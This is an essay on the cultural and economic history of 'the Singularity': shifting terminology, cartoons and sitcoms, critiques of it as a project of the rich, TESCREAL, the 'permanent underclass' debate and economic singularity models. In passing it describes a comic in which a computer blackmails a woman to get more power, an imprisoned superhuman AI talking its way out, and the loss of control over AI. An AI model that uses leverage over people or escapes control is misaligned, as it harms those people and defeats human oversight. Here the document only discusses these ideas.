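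In Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks words in scanned books, "superintelligence" begins to rise noticeably in 2014. Not everyone followed Bostrom. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) tried to recombine the meanings and found three features in all careful accounts of the Singularity: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. This is more orderly than mixing the meanings indiscriminately, because the features are close to Yudkowsky's core claims, which are compatible. But requiring all three would exclude a superhuman mind that arrived without acceleration, which Vinge's definition would include.

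Recent research mostly uses the replacement words. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has Good's phrase in its title, and "singularity" appears in its bibliography in the titles of older works, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's "Simple equations for Vinge's technological singularity". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the abbreviations for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the types by whether AI has to speed up software alone, software and chip design, or both of these and chip manufacturing. Philosophers have been slower to change, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still has a section headed "Singularity", which explains the term using the idea of superintelligence.

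Technical writers who keep the word "singularity" can mean something exact by it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses "intelligence explosion" for the general idea but cites the term "software-only singularity" for the case in which AI does all the research on its own software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A stand for the quality of the software, λ for how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research effort rises in step with A, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

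Growth is exponential when λ equals β and hyperbolic when λ is larger, in which case the equation has a finite-time singularity, like von Foerster's population curve. According to the paper, the ratio λ/β is difficult to estimate well for frontier AI. The word "singularity", which Vinge took from the physics of black holes, now also has a mathematical use, at least among people who model AI progress.

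Some heads of AI companies, however, do use the word. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis have all said that the singularity is here or close, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential". These are examples rather than a count, but they suggest that the word is now used more in interviews than in research paper titles.

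"Superintelligence" has begun to acquire an aura of its own. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that Axios mentions, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting a godlike machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it, a complaint much like Szabo's about the Singularity. In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He used it as a new name for the AI that companies already sell, and told the delegates that whoever wins it, wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects that such terms mislead the public and lawmakers about what computers do.

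## Cartoons and television comedy, 2010 to 2016

The Singularity reached American prime-time television on 30 September 2010, in an episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. According to the synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes, the physicist Sheldon Cooper tries to extend his life because he otherwise won't live long enough to download his consciousness into a robot body. Several popular web comics also joked about the Singularity in these years. Many people probably got their first explanation of the word from a joke of this kind.

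### Sixty years is not enough

*Encountering Science in a Sitcom* (Graf, 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, goes through the episode scene by scene. The episode opens with Sheldon at a row of whiteboards, using his family history to work out when he will die. He gives himself sixty years at best, which is not enough to reach "the earliest estimate of the singularity", when people will be able to move their consciousness into machines and become immortal. His flatmate Leonard asks whether he is upset about missing the chance to be "some sort of freakish self-aware robot".

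Sheldon replaces his Thursday pizza with Brussels sprouts and gets stomach pains that he takes for cholera. He goes jogging with his neighbour Penny and falls down the stairs. He then stays in his bedroom and sends out a screen on wheels that shows his face, with one of his T-shirts hanging below it. The device can't turn a doorknob. Later he meets Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, in a restaurant. Wozniak would happily sign Sheldon's 1977 Apple II if Sheldon had it with him, so Sheldon runs out with the computer, falls down the stairs again and breaks it.

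Nothing in Sheldon's Singularity becomes smarter than people. He imagines his own mind transferred to a machine that would outlast his body. He places the change on a timeline without mentioning what would drive it, and readily predicts that a unified theory of physics, cold fusion and the "dogapus" will come with it. He thinks only of how he himself would benefit. By Vinge's definition this is not yet a Singularity, though an uploaded mind could become superhuman later if someone sped it up or improved it.

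The Weird Things post *the singularity makes it to prime time tv. sort of* (2010), written the next day, described Sheldon as channelling Kurzweil's "unbound utopian optimism". The description fits Sheldon's hope of immortality but not his timeline. Sixty years from 2010 is 2070, 25 years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, so by Kurzweil's estimate Sheldon would not have needed to give up pizza to live to see it.

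The same blogger thought the Singularity Institute was celebrating its appearance on a mainstream sitcom when its vision had become a punchline. The show mostly makes fun of Sheldon, though. In the scenes Graf describes, his plan fails because of vegetables, stairs and a doorknob, and nobody argues that uploading is impossible.

Graf also noticed that whenever Sheldon uses a difficult word, the writers have another character restate it more simply, as when Penny turns "cybernetics" into "robot stuff". The other characters only simplify what Sheldon says and don't correct his definition of the Singularity, so viewers in more than fifty countries could learn from the show that it is the day people turn into robots.

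### The laptop that went to heaven

Randall Munroe's strip "Singularity" appeared in April 2016 in *xkcd*, his stick-figure web comic about science and computing. A man is typing when a voice from outside the panel tells him that the singularity is here. When he asks "Really?", his laptop answers "Yup!" and rises from the desk with him hanging on to it. It calls out "So long, suckers!", refuses to let him print the file he was working on, and leaves. In the next room he finds his phone still on the table. The phone explains that it was not a true believer and that the two of them must now face the tribulation together. He says okay and goes to look for a book. The fan-written guide *explain xkcd* has a full transcript.

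Munroe's strip borrows the Rapture, a Christian belief about the end of the world, but has it happen to computers. In the Christian belief, God lifts the faithful bodily into heaven, and in many versions everyone left behind goes through a period of chaos and suffering called the tribulation.

As usual in *xkcd*, a second joke appears when a reader hovers over the picture. The man had assumed he could stop wearing clothes once society collapsed, but this apparently breaks a rule of quantum gravity. Physicists call a singularity without an event horizon "naked", and many suspect that nature doesn't allow one. The joke compares the collapse of society to that of a star, and clothes to the event horizon.

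The machines in this strip have minds of their own, but nothing shows that they are smarter than the man. They don't improve themselves either, and the Singularity simply arrives. Munroe does keep some of the idea that people can't see past the Singularity, since nobody on the ground learns where the laptop went or what it will do there. The computers benefit, but the man loses an unsaved file, and no human gets richer or lives longer.

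Vinge had argued, against Good, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool. The strip is silly, but its laptop that won't print sums up his point well.

### Rapture of the nerds

The comparison with the Rapture was already old in 2016. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, credits "rapture for nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, whose *The Cassini Division* (1998) contains the line, though someone may well have used it earlier on a mailing list. People usually quote the phrase as a put-down, but in MacLeod's book the nerds' prediction comes true. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the now more common wording, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, as the title of a 2012 novel.

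Others made the comparison seriously. *Lanier's losing his edge?*, a September 2000 discussion on the Extropians' mailing list, quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's warning that a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism" could transform human experience more powerfully than any earlier ideology or religion. One reason he gave was that the people building the technology were largely "true believers", the same words Munroe later gave to the phone.

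In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes describes transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, as a modern form of a very old wish to transform the body and society. Before the Enlightenment, people expressed this wish only through spiritual practices, magical medicine and millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age. Afterwards, some expressed it through science. The article appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, next to Ronald Cole-Turner's "The Singularity and the Rapture". The journal later published a symposium on AI and apocalypticism, which Geraci and Robinson introduced in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*.

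Some Christians have drawn a similar comparison. *a comic for saturday* (Choi, 2009), a post on a Christian blog, draws a lesson about a coping mechanism from a cartoon about "techno-nerds". Choi wrote that people master some small field to cover an inner emptiness and hope that the world "will conform to our speculative fiction". In Choi's view, only the Cross could fill that emptiness.

The comparison with the Rapture fits Kurzweil's Singularity better than Good's. Kurzweil's version includes an escape from death, a new body and a predicted date, and he hopes to bring back his father. Good's paragraph has none of these. The Rapture also rewards faith, whereas belief would not affect whether an intelligence explosion happened. If it ended in extinction, as Good and Vinge both feared, believers would die with everyone else.

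Even a close resemblance doesn't refute a forecast. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and those stories weren't evidence that aeroplanes were impossible. Hughes's history supports the same conclusion. If the Enlightenment turned religious hopes into research on health and longevity, and some of that research worked, then we can infer little about whether a project will succeed from its religious origins.

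Know Your Meme quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely. He recalled the domed cities and jet-pack commuting imagined in his childhood. Pinker is right, and looking like an old picture of heaven doesn't make a future unlikely either.

The comparison does matter when the evidence is someone's word. A person who badly wants to live forever may be too easily satisfied with a chart that shows immortality arriving within their lifetime. This is a good reason to check the chart, and several of Kurzweil's do badly when checked, but the check has to rest on evidence about transistors and brains.

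### Comics that kept the loop

*Dinosaur Comics*, by Ryan North, uses the same drawings in every strip and changes only the words. One strip about the Singularity pleased readers of LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The person who posted it there called it "pretty much in line with the Singularity Institute's views". Another reader objected that it left out Friendly AI, which set the Institute apart from other groups. They settled on the narrower claim that the strip used the Institute's definition of the Singularity, the intelligence explosion, rather than Kurzweil's.

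At least one popular cartoon had the loop right, in the judgment of people who cared a great deal about it and were quick to complain. The objection still had some merit, because Friendly AI was the Institute's answer to the question of who gains and who loses. Without it, readers learn about the intelligence explosion but not why they should worry about it.

North was less strict in another Dinosaur Comics strip, in which the hero, T-Rex, uploads a copy of his brain and names it Cyber-Rex 2000. He keeps asking it to track his appointments and look up how much two cups of butter weigh. "I'm not a digital assistant," it protests. "I'm you." It soon wants to kill him. The copy is no smarter than the original, and the comedy comes from T-Rex treating a person as an appliance. The story is also a fair objection to Sheldon's plan, since Sheldon never considers that the immortal one might be a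 copy.

The fullest version of Good's idea is in a strip from the comic *Subnormality*, transcribed on Subnormality Wiki's *The Universal Child*. Researchers are having a late-night snack and planning the next day's tests when their machine becomes self-aware. After five years of work, it is advanced enough to do the rest by itself, and within minutes its growing processing capacity makes it omnipotent. It takes on a visible form, perhaps only for their convenience. It repairs a dead fluorescent bulb and a cracked window, and heals the narrator's smoke-damaged lungs and short sight. The narrator wonders whether the machine is God, or whether the researchers are God for having built it. Then a colleague finds that it has removed the anchovies from his pizza, and the answer given is "It is not God."

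Here a machine improves itself until it surpasses everyone, and it brings some of the cures that Kurzweil promised. The joke is about the fourth question, who gains and who loses. The machine has treated anchovies as an imperfection, like a crack or a scar, without asking the man who was eating them. The Institute worried about the same thing on a larger scale. A mind that powerful could easily find out whether someone likes anchovies, so the lasting problem would be if it didn't care.

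Zach Weinersmith's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* often returned to these subjects. In January 2010, a LessWrong member posted one of its strips in a thread titled *Comic about the Singularity*. The member complained that Weinersmith clearly hadn't read the right essays by Yudkowsky on life after the Singularity, though Vinge thought nobody had much basis for predicting what that life would be like. Another reader found the comic "quite (half unintentionally) insightful", and a third enjoyed the break from heavy posts.

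A later strip in the series, "A Short History of Tool Use", draws the loop without a mind in it. A human uses a wrench on a rock, then a chain of linked wrenches on a tower, and then the chain on their own head, which represents intelligence amplification. In the last panel, the human is gone and the chain has closed into a ring. One LessWrong reader doubted that anyone who didn't already know about self-improving AI would understand the strip.

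In Weinersmith (2016), a *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* comic, one character has read that the human brain is faster than a supercomputer. The other asks why a day of supercomputer time then costs more than a year of a poor person's time. The only answer is a joke that maybe the computer is better at negotiating. Elsewhere, a computer tells a woman called Sally that it has her browser history, and she promises to get it more power. It uses blackmail, a more conventional method than that of Vinge's imprisoned superhuman, which talked its way out with helpful advice. The computer is clearly winning, but it doesn't need to be cleverer than an ordinary criminal.

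### What the forum collected

Two days after the *Big Bang Theory* episode, a LessWrong member started a thread to collect references to the Singularity and related topics "in the culture at large", giving public relations as the reason. The member asked contributors to note whether each example took the idea seriously or ridiculed it.

The list shows what people inside the movement noticed, and much of it has little to do with superhuman minds. Its many *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* strips include jokes about ageing, free will, simulated worlds and careless extrapolation of exponential trends. The contributors followed immortality especially closely, so they, like the sitcom, were grouping long life with the Singularity.

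The contributors resented weak arguments more than jokes. One complained about an article on the science-fiction site io9 headed "Why the Singularity isn't going to happen". According to this contributor, the writer argued that past technologies, such as those of the industrial revolution, had not produced paradise, but never got from "it won't be that great" to "it won't even happen". The contributor summed up the article as "it's geek religion, man".

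A thread like this can't measure public opinion, because the contributors volunteered, already cared about the subject, and reported what they happened to read and watch, which was mostly web comics and science fiction. Nobody counted the cartoons that used the word differently, or the people who saw a cartoon and forgot it.

Enthusiasts had more of a sense of humour than the complaints suggest. The blogger Socrates, who runs a site about the Singularity, posted a cartoon about killer robots in *Change of Plans* (2011). It had been circulating in the movement for a while, and he had laughed at it each of the dozen times he read it.

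### Why it is always a laptop

Cartoonists can draw a laptop and expect everyone to know what it is for and how it fails, but they have no way to draw a mind beyond human understanding. Writers of serious fiction have the same difficulty, and the SF Encyclopedia describes some ways around it, such as showing how the Singularity affects animals.

Writing the mind's dialogue is just as hard, because writers can only give it lines they can think of themselves. The superhero comic *PS238* has a vastly intelligent character called the Singularity. In the comments at PS238, one reader asked why all the high intelligences seemed to have eccentric personalities "with plenty of snark". Another heard the character in the voice of a bad-tempered Hollywood agent from the television series *Entourage*, and a third thought the character had got a measurement wrong.

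A superhuman mind is also bad for a plot. The LessWrong thread quotes Jason Iannone, of the humour site Cracked, on the video game *Halo*, in which an AI called Cortana helps a soldier fight. Cortana can take over a whole city's weapons remotely, so she doesn't need the soldier. Iannone wrote that the game would probably have sold fewer copies if the soldier had sat in the cafeteria eating tacos while she did the work.

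Some jokes about the Singularity draw on everyday annoyance with familiar machines. In one xkcd strip, a woman looks at a friend's hopelessly broken server and advises him to shut it down and wait for the Singularity. Another xkcd strip contains the prediction that within five minutes of the Singularity's appearance somebody will suggest defragging it, once a familiar chore for owners of slow Windows computers. Weird Things' *we interrupt your regular transmission…* (2010), a spoof written as if in 2050, has an uploaded blogger living in something like an old smartphone. He counts his age in years without a total system crash and is grateful that Windows 23 has fixed the faults of Windows 22.

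The drawback of this comedy is that it makes the Singularity look like a bad product launch. The humour site Something Awful had already treated it that way in 2007, in a post that mocked Honda's Asimo robot for failing to get down a staircase. A clumsy robot is some evidence about robotics, but I. J. Good's loop needs a machine that is skilled at designing machines, which doesn't require the ability to walk.

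TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling conventions, uses "soft singularities" for inventions such as the steam engine, motor transport and the computer. Its "hard" singularities wipe people out or turn them into radio waves. Vinge used "soft" and "hard" to describe how fast a takeoff happens. The soft kind on TV Tropes isn't a Singularity in his sense, because it involves no smarter-than-human intelligence.

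Munroe came closest to conveying an incomprehensible mind by not depicting it. explain xkcd's *Tamagotchi Hive* covers a strip about a computer network that runs trillions of Tamagotchis, the virtual pets that children carried on keyrings in the 1990s. The hidden text reads, "The Singularity happened, but not to us." People gain nothing from whatever the pets have become, and nobody outside can tell what it is like.

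### "Rich and white"

Know Your Meme also reproduces a cartoon in which someone sums up the Singularity as nerd talk for a future where "being rich and white will be even more awesome". This is probably the strip from the web comic *Pictures for Sad Children* that made one LessWrong reader "facepalm pretty damn hard". TV Tropes had been quoting the strip for some time, and the reader finally added a quotation there with an opposing view.

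The cartoon is only about who gains. It has no superhuman mind, no loop of self-improvement and no horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. As an account of what Vinge meant it is wrong, because money and skin colour would not protect anyone from the extinction he feared. It works much better as a criticism of a future of very long lives, perfect virtual holidays and a factory on every table, which would give people who were already comfortable more of what they had. The price of a Summit ticket or a summer at Singularity University suggested that the audience for this future was already well off.

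## The Singularity as an escape for the rich

Some critics have made the cartoon's charge seriously. Andrew Orlowski, a British technology journalist, described the Singularity to Ashlee Vance of the New York Times as "rich people building a lifeboat". Vance's article, "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday", appeared in the business section on 13 June 2010 and described Singularity University and the wealthy people around it. Vance reported that some followers of the Singularity expected humanity to divide into Haves, with superior intelligence and lives of hundreds of years, and Have-Nots, who would keep their old-fashioned bodies and beliefs.

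Orlowski had some evidence for his view. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, a summary of the report, describes the people on the courses as a select group of company heads, inventors and investors. Peter Diamandis tells them that he aims to live 700 years, and when they chuckle he adds that he means it. The University also encouraged students who started companies to donate a small share of the business to it, according to *Kamp Kurzweil* (2010), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter.

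Diamandis, though, did not expect long life to be scarce, like seats in a lifeboat. For children born that year, he said, it would be "a matter of choice". Kurzweil's law leads to the same conclusion, because if prices fall fast enough, the rich only get to buy the early versions that don't work very well. That has been true of computers but is much less true of medicine, where the cost of developing a new drug rose for decades. The argument is therefore weakest for long life, which is what people hoping to escape want most.

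The science writer John Horgan criticized Vance's report in *Singularity Schtick*, published by Scientific American, calling it "an enormous puff piece". He objected to the implication that the Singularity deserved respect because smart, successful people believed in it. He wrote that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. A writer for The New Atlantis agreed that the report was credulous.

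Horgan's rule also counts against Orlowski's criticism, because having rich believers doesn't make a forecast true or false. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), about a writer who had sorted futurist groups by their members' sex, race and class and almost ignored the future. Knowing who holds a belief can help explain why it spreads and whose interests it serves, but it can't establish whether anyone can build a mind smarter than ours.

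People who took the Singularity seriously disliked the report for another reason. A LessWrong reader complained that Vance had mixed many different ideas together and written far too much about Kurzweil, including his views on nutrition. This reader thought the word had become so tied to utopian storytelling that the Singularity Institute might have to stop using it. Another reader pointed out that the Institute would then have to change its name, as it later did. A MetaFilter commenter similarly said that the Singularity had begun as a point beyond which nobody could predict anything, and that people's optimism about technology had turned it into a utopia that was "above all things, pleasant".

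In *The New York Times explained*, Salim Ismail (2010), the head of Singularity University, accepted Vance's facts but found the focus too narrow. Eighty students from 35 countries were about to spend ten weeks on problems such as clean water, home energy and food. This is a fair defence of the summer course, but Orlowski and Ismail were disagreeing about Kurzweil's vision of the future, not Vinge's.

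### Arguments about power

*The Singularity Won't Save You* (Carrico, 2007) argued that talk of the Singularity gives people two excuses to bypass democracy. One is that a benevolent superintelligence will solve everyone's problems, so nobody needs politics. The other is that a dangerous superintelligence is so urgent a threat that a few experts must decide for everyone else.

Michael Anissimov, a Singularity enthusiast, wrote that smarter beings would think up better ways to run a civilisation, such as fusion power, solar panels in space and factories without waste. Dale Carrico replied that people already have the intelligence for this, and that the greedy, short-term politics of those in power stands in the way. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly work on a similar theme, describes a movement that claims to rise above left and right, and wants technology that enhances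 intelligence in order to solve all other problems.

Carrico's reply works better for some problems than others. Hunger in a world with enough food is mostly a political problem, but nobody yet knows how to run a commercial fusion plant or cure Alzheimer's disease, and no election will provide that knowledge. A danger can also be real even if it is convenient for powerful people. If superhuman machines are coming, Carrico's demand for public deliberation is more pressing, though he thought the machines were a fantasy.

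Carrico worried less about the true believers than about corporate and military interests looking for a new rhetoric, and he was right about who would pick the idea up. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling disagreed in a 2013 contribution to Edge, an online magazine. "A Singularity has no business model", Sterling wrote, and no major power group wanted one. That was reasonable in 2013, but some of the world's largest companies are now trying to build superintelligence, and their business model is to sell work that people used to do for wages.

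Horgan also changed his mind about the danger. When he debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, he joked that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer on a drug trip, and that it was a bummer. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) wrote that the movement now scared him, because of ChatGPT and because its billionaires had grown close to President Trump. He described it as a mutant form of "tech-fueled capitalism" whose leaders want money and power, as the old robber barons did, but also "more brains, territory, life". He still doubts most of the science, so he mainly fears the believers.

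Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, made a stranger argument about capitalism in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". He wrote that the Singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He pointed to exponential technological growth that even geniuses could not extrapolate far ahead, profound changes in human life, and people's embrace of a fusion with machines. He also pointed to markets and bureaucracies, vast inhuman systems for processing information that kept expanding while treating people, including those who ran them, as disposable.

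All this fits Ulam's sentence very well, and Kurzweil's 2005 definition nearly as well. It doesn't fit Vinge's because, as Shalizi wrote, these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A market can settle millions of prices that no planner could work out, but nobody can ask it to design a better market. The closest match in Vinge's 1993 paper is the computer network that wakes up together with its users, and by Shalizi's account nothing woke up. His argument shows that a society can go through most of what people expect from a Singularity, including that some people lose out, without any superhuman mind.

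### TESCREAL

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published the broadest version of this charge. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (looking to immortality and the settlement of space), Rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky), Effective Altruism (trying to do as much good as possible with each donation) and longtermism (giving great weight to people in the far future). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of why building human-level AI became such a dominant goal.

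They trace that goal to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that both projects treat intelligence as a single quantity to maximise and promise utopia to those who have it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that fear of an apocalypse has driven members of these movements to build such AI first, rather than stopping them from developing it. It also argues that the "humanity" they hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

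The evidence linking the Singularity to eugenics is stronger than the idea's defenders might like. Good himself looked to breeding for genius as the fallback if machines fell short. But this ancestry doesn't show whether the idea is correct, and neither does its resemblance to the Rapture. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation while campaigning for eugenics, and correlation coefficients still work. Likewise, whether Good's four steps are sound doesn't depend on their author's politics.

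The bundle also includes both people who are racing to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which sets out the charge without endorsing it, calls the seven movements distinct but overlapping. The rich did not invent these ideas either. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Moravec and Szabo worked out much of the shared worldview on an obscure mailing list with about 100 members before the billionaires became involved.

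*Views on AI aren't binary* also reports a more pointed explanation, that elites worry about extinction because it may be the only harm from AI that would reach them. That may well be some people's motive, but it is hard to reconcile with Orlowski's lifeboat. If extinction would reach the rich too, they have no lifeboat, and everyone else has at least as much reason to prevent it.

### The permanent underclass

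By 2025, people in the AI industry were making a class argument about themselves. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, explained the phrase "permanent underclass" to the political scientist Rory Truex. The phrase describes a future in which AI can do everything a person can, and rich people rent machines that are better and cheaper than workers. Workers lose their leverage, and everyone stays in the class they were already in.

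Scott Alexander explains the reasoning behind the freeze in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. Everybody also has about equally good AI investment advice, so all capital grows at about the same rate. If it grows a thousandfold, someone who began with nothing still has nothing, and someone who began with $10,000 has $10 million. Someone who began with $10 million has $10 billion, which is still a thousand times as much as the person who began with $10,000.

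The person with $10 million in this example is far behind but hardly belongs to an underclass, unless prices have risen just as fast. The real trouble is for people who own nothing and depend on wages. The size of the underclass therefore depends on how many people hold shares, land or a claim on the state when wages stop.

*Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, an analysis by the social-media research company Pulsar, describes how the phrase "permanent underclass" spread. It had appeared occasionally in discussions of inequality, with no particular link to AI, before people in Silicon Valley adopted it during 2025. Kyle Chayka's New Yorker article that October brought it to a wider public. Chayka traced much of the theory behind it to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, who doesn't seem to have used the phrase in public. By the summer of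 2026, people were applying the phrase to missing out on a cheap mortgage, and cryptocurrency promoters were selling ways to escape the underclass. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote "Not on my watch" and proposed taxes on wealth and on AI data centres.

Sun's essay for the New York Times appeared on 30 April 2026, after more than 50 interviews. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun (2026) quotes the essay's central finding that most people she knows in the AI industry "think the median person is screwed" and have no idea what to do about it. She had asked researchers at the leading companies, off the record, how an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs should prepare for the future. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi, an interviewer for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that almost all of them said they had no idea. Their employers often publicly promise abundance for everyone.

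Sun told Truex that the phrase "permanent underclass" is partly a joke and that most people in Silicon Valley don't sincerely expect the extreme version. But she found a widespread expectation that AI will, by default, increase inequality and make it harder to move up. Young engineers told her they had to take a particular job to escape the permanent underclass, so fear of it helps draw workers to the companies that might create it. When her essay spread on Instagram, many readers replied that America already had an underclass and that they were in it.

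### Why many economists disagree

Sun reported that most economists and AI experts don't expect the extreme case. One reason is the Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper way of making something leads people to use so much more of it that the total resources used go up. For example, if AI halves the human hours needed for each piece of software, and the lower price leads customers to buy three times as much, programmers work 50 per cent more hours in total. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used this argument against the idea of a permanent underclass.

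Whether programmers keep their jobs depends on how much of the work still needs a human. If AI removes 99 per cent of the hours, customers have to buy a hundred times as much software to keep the same number of programmers busy. If it removes all of them, no increase in demand will help. Sun made the same objection, that even if demand rises as the paradox predicts, something other than a person may meet it.

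The economist Alex Imas has suggested that spending would move towards services that people value having a human provide, such as care, teaching and coaching. Sun thinks this is partly right, but doubts that enough people could afford these services. When her therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude instead. The rich could hire more coaches and personal trainers, but would still have only 24 hours a day to spend with them.

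Sun also gave Truex a reason to discount what AI workers believe. Many of them have only worked in software, which is unusually easy to automate because there is a huge amount of public code to learn from, most of the relevant information is already in the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Nursing and sales are very different. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, expects a long "messy middle" in which most jobs survive and the losses fall on some of the best-paid ones.

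Much of this disagreement is about when machines will take over human work and how much of it they will take. The economists' examples come from economies where machines took over some tasks and left others to people. Good's ultraintelligent machine would leave no intellectual work that people do better, and cheap robots could do much of the remaining work. An economist who thinks such a machine is far off can reject the prediction of a permanent underclass without denying that the machine might create one. Sun doesn't predict the extreme case either, but she quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's warning that "the short run can be a lifetime".

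Institutions matter in the short run too. Sun told Qureshi that when twentieth-century factories automated, managers often had to bargain with unions, which won wage rises tied to productivity gains. Most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them. In Shalizi's terms, people eventually gained some control over the last Singularity, but it took organisation and many decades.

### Ownership and control

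Every version of the class reading, from the lifeboat to the frozen shares, assumes that the machines will keep working for their owners. Good thought his machine would bring benefits only if it was docile, and Vinge described a runaway "beyond any hope of control". If they were right to worry, a billionaire's shares in an AI company would become worthless just when the company succeeded. Some people in the industry wouldn't mind humans losing control, which is disturbing but is not a plan to keep the rich on top. One of them told Sun he feared that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show.

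Five very rich men from the upper levels of the hedge-fund world paid the writer Douglas Rushkoff for his views on the future. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and whether Google was really building Kurzweil a new home for his mind. One had nearly finished an underground bunker and wanted to know how to keep authority over his guards after a collapse. IEET's *Survival of the Richest* quotes Rushkoff calling the escape such people imagine "a lifeboat for the elite". The collapse they feared was not the Singularity, but the question about the guards is a small version of the control problem, and it applies even more strongly to a guard who is smarter than the owner.

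The problem nearly disappears if rich people become the superhumans themselves, because they then don't need to control a separate machine. Vinge (2010) included this possibility in *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk he gave a month after Vance's report, where he wrote that we may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Vance's Haves are people of this kind, and so is the "rather sinister elite" that one of Vinge's reviewers had feared in 1993. The class reading therefore fits intelligence amplification, and Kurzweil's merger with machines, much better than it fits Good's machine. So far, though, separate machines are well ahead of brain implants.

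Owners could also profit greatly if each gain in intelligence were smaller than the last and the machines levelled off slightly above the smartest person. Such machines might do nearly all paid work, and people might keep them under control for decades. Good expected an intelligence explosion instead, but neither his definition nor Vinge's rules out superhuman minds that somebody owns. Who profits would also depend on governments, which could tax the owners or take shares in their companies.

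"Permanent" is the hardest part of "permanent underclass" to defend, because it requires confidently predicting that property law, share registers and human owners will all survive the arrival of minds that people can't predict. But a temporary underclass could still ruin a life. Sun's 17-year-old would be 47 by the end of a thirty-year plateau that would barely show on Kurzweil's chart.

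## The economists' singularity: growth without limit

Economists have turned the popular picture of coming riches into a testable claim. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, described an economic singularity in which growth rises rapidly after computing and AI cross some boundary, as improvements cascade through the economy. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) revises a working paper first circulated in 2015, which set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

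An economy could pass this threshold with machines that were just good and cheap enough to do the work, even if none were smarter than a person.

### Hammers and hands

The forecast depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase the number of machines per worker when machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. (Quiggin's knife-edge involved a different elasticity, the one for how much computing people buy.)

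*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers to illustrate a low elasticity. A person has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain value. If the elasticity is above 1, extra machines stay useful even without extra workers.

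Suppose workers and owners each get half of an economy's income. The number of machines then grows 10,000-fold, while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Workers' share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | almost 100% | 4 times as high |
| 1 | 100 times as high | 50% | 100 times as high |
| 2 | 2,550 times as high | 1% | 50 times as high |

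In the top row, adding machines can at most double output, because the shortage of workers limits production. In the bottom row, output keeps growing as long as people keep building machines, and nearly all the income goes to the machines' owners. So the same number determines both whether growth can take off and who gets the income.

Workers in the bottom row are still 50 times richer than before. But wages can also fall. If a machine can replace a worker completely, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs. Nordhaus gave the example of "lightning calculators", people in the nineteenth century who could add several columns of figures at once, and who were no longer needed after calculating machines arrived.

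### Six tests on American data

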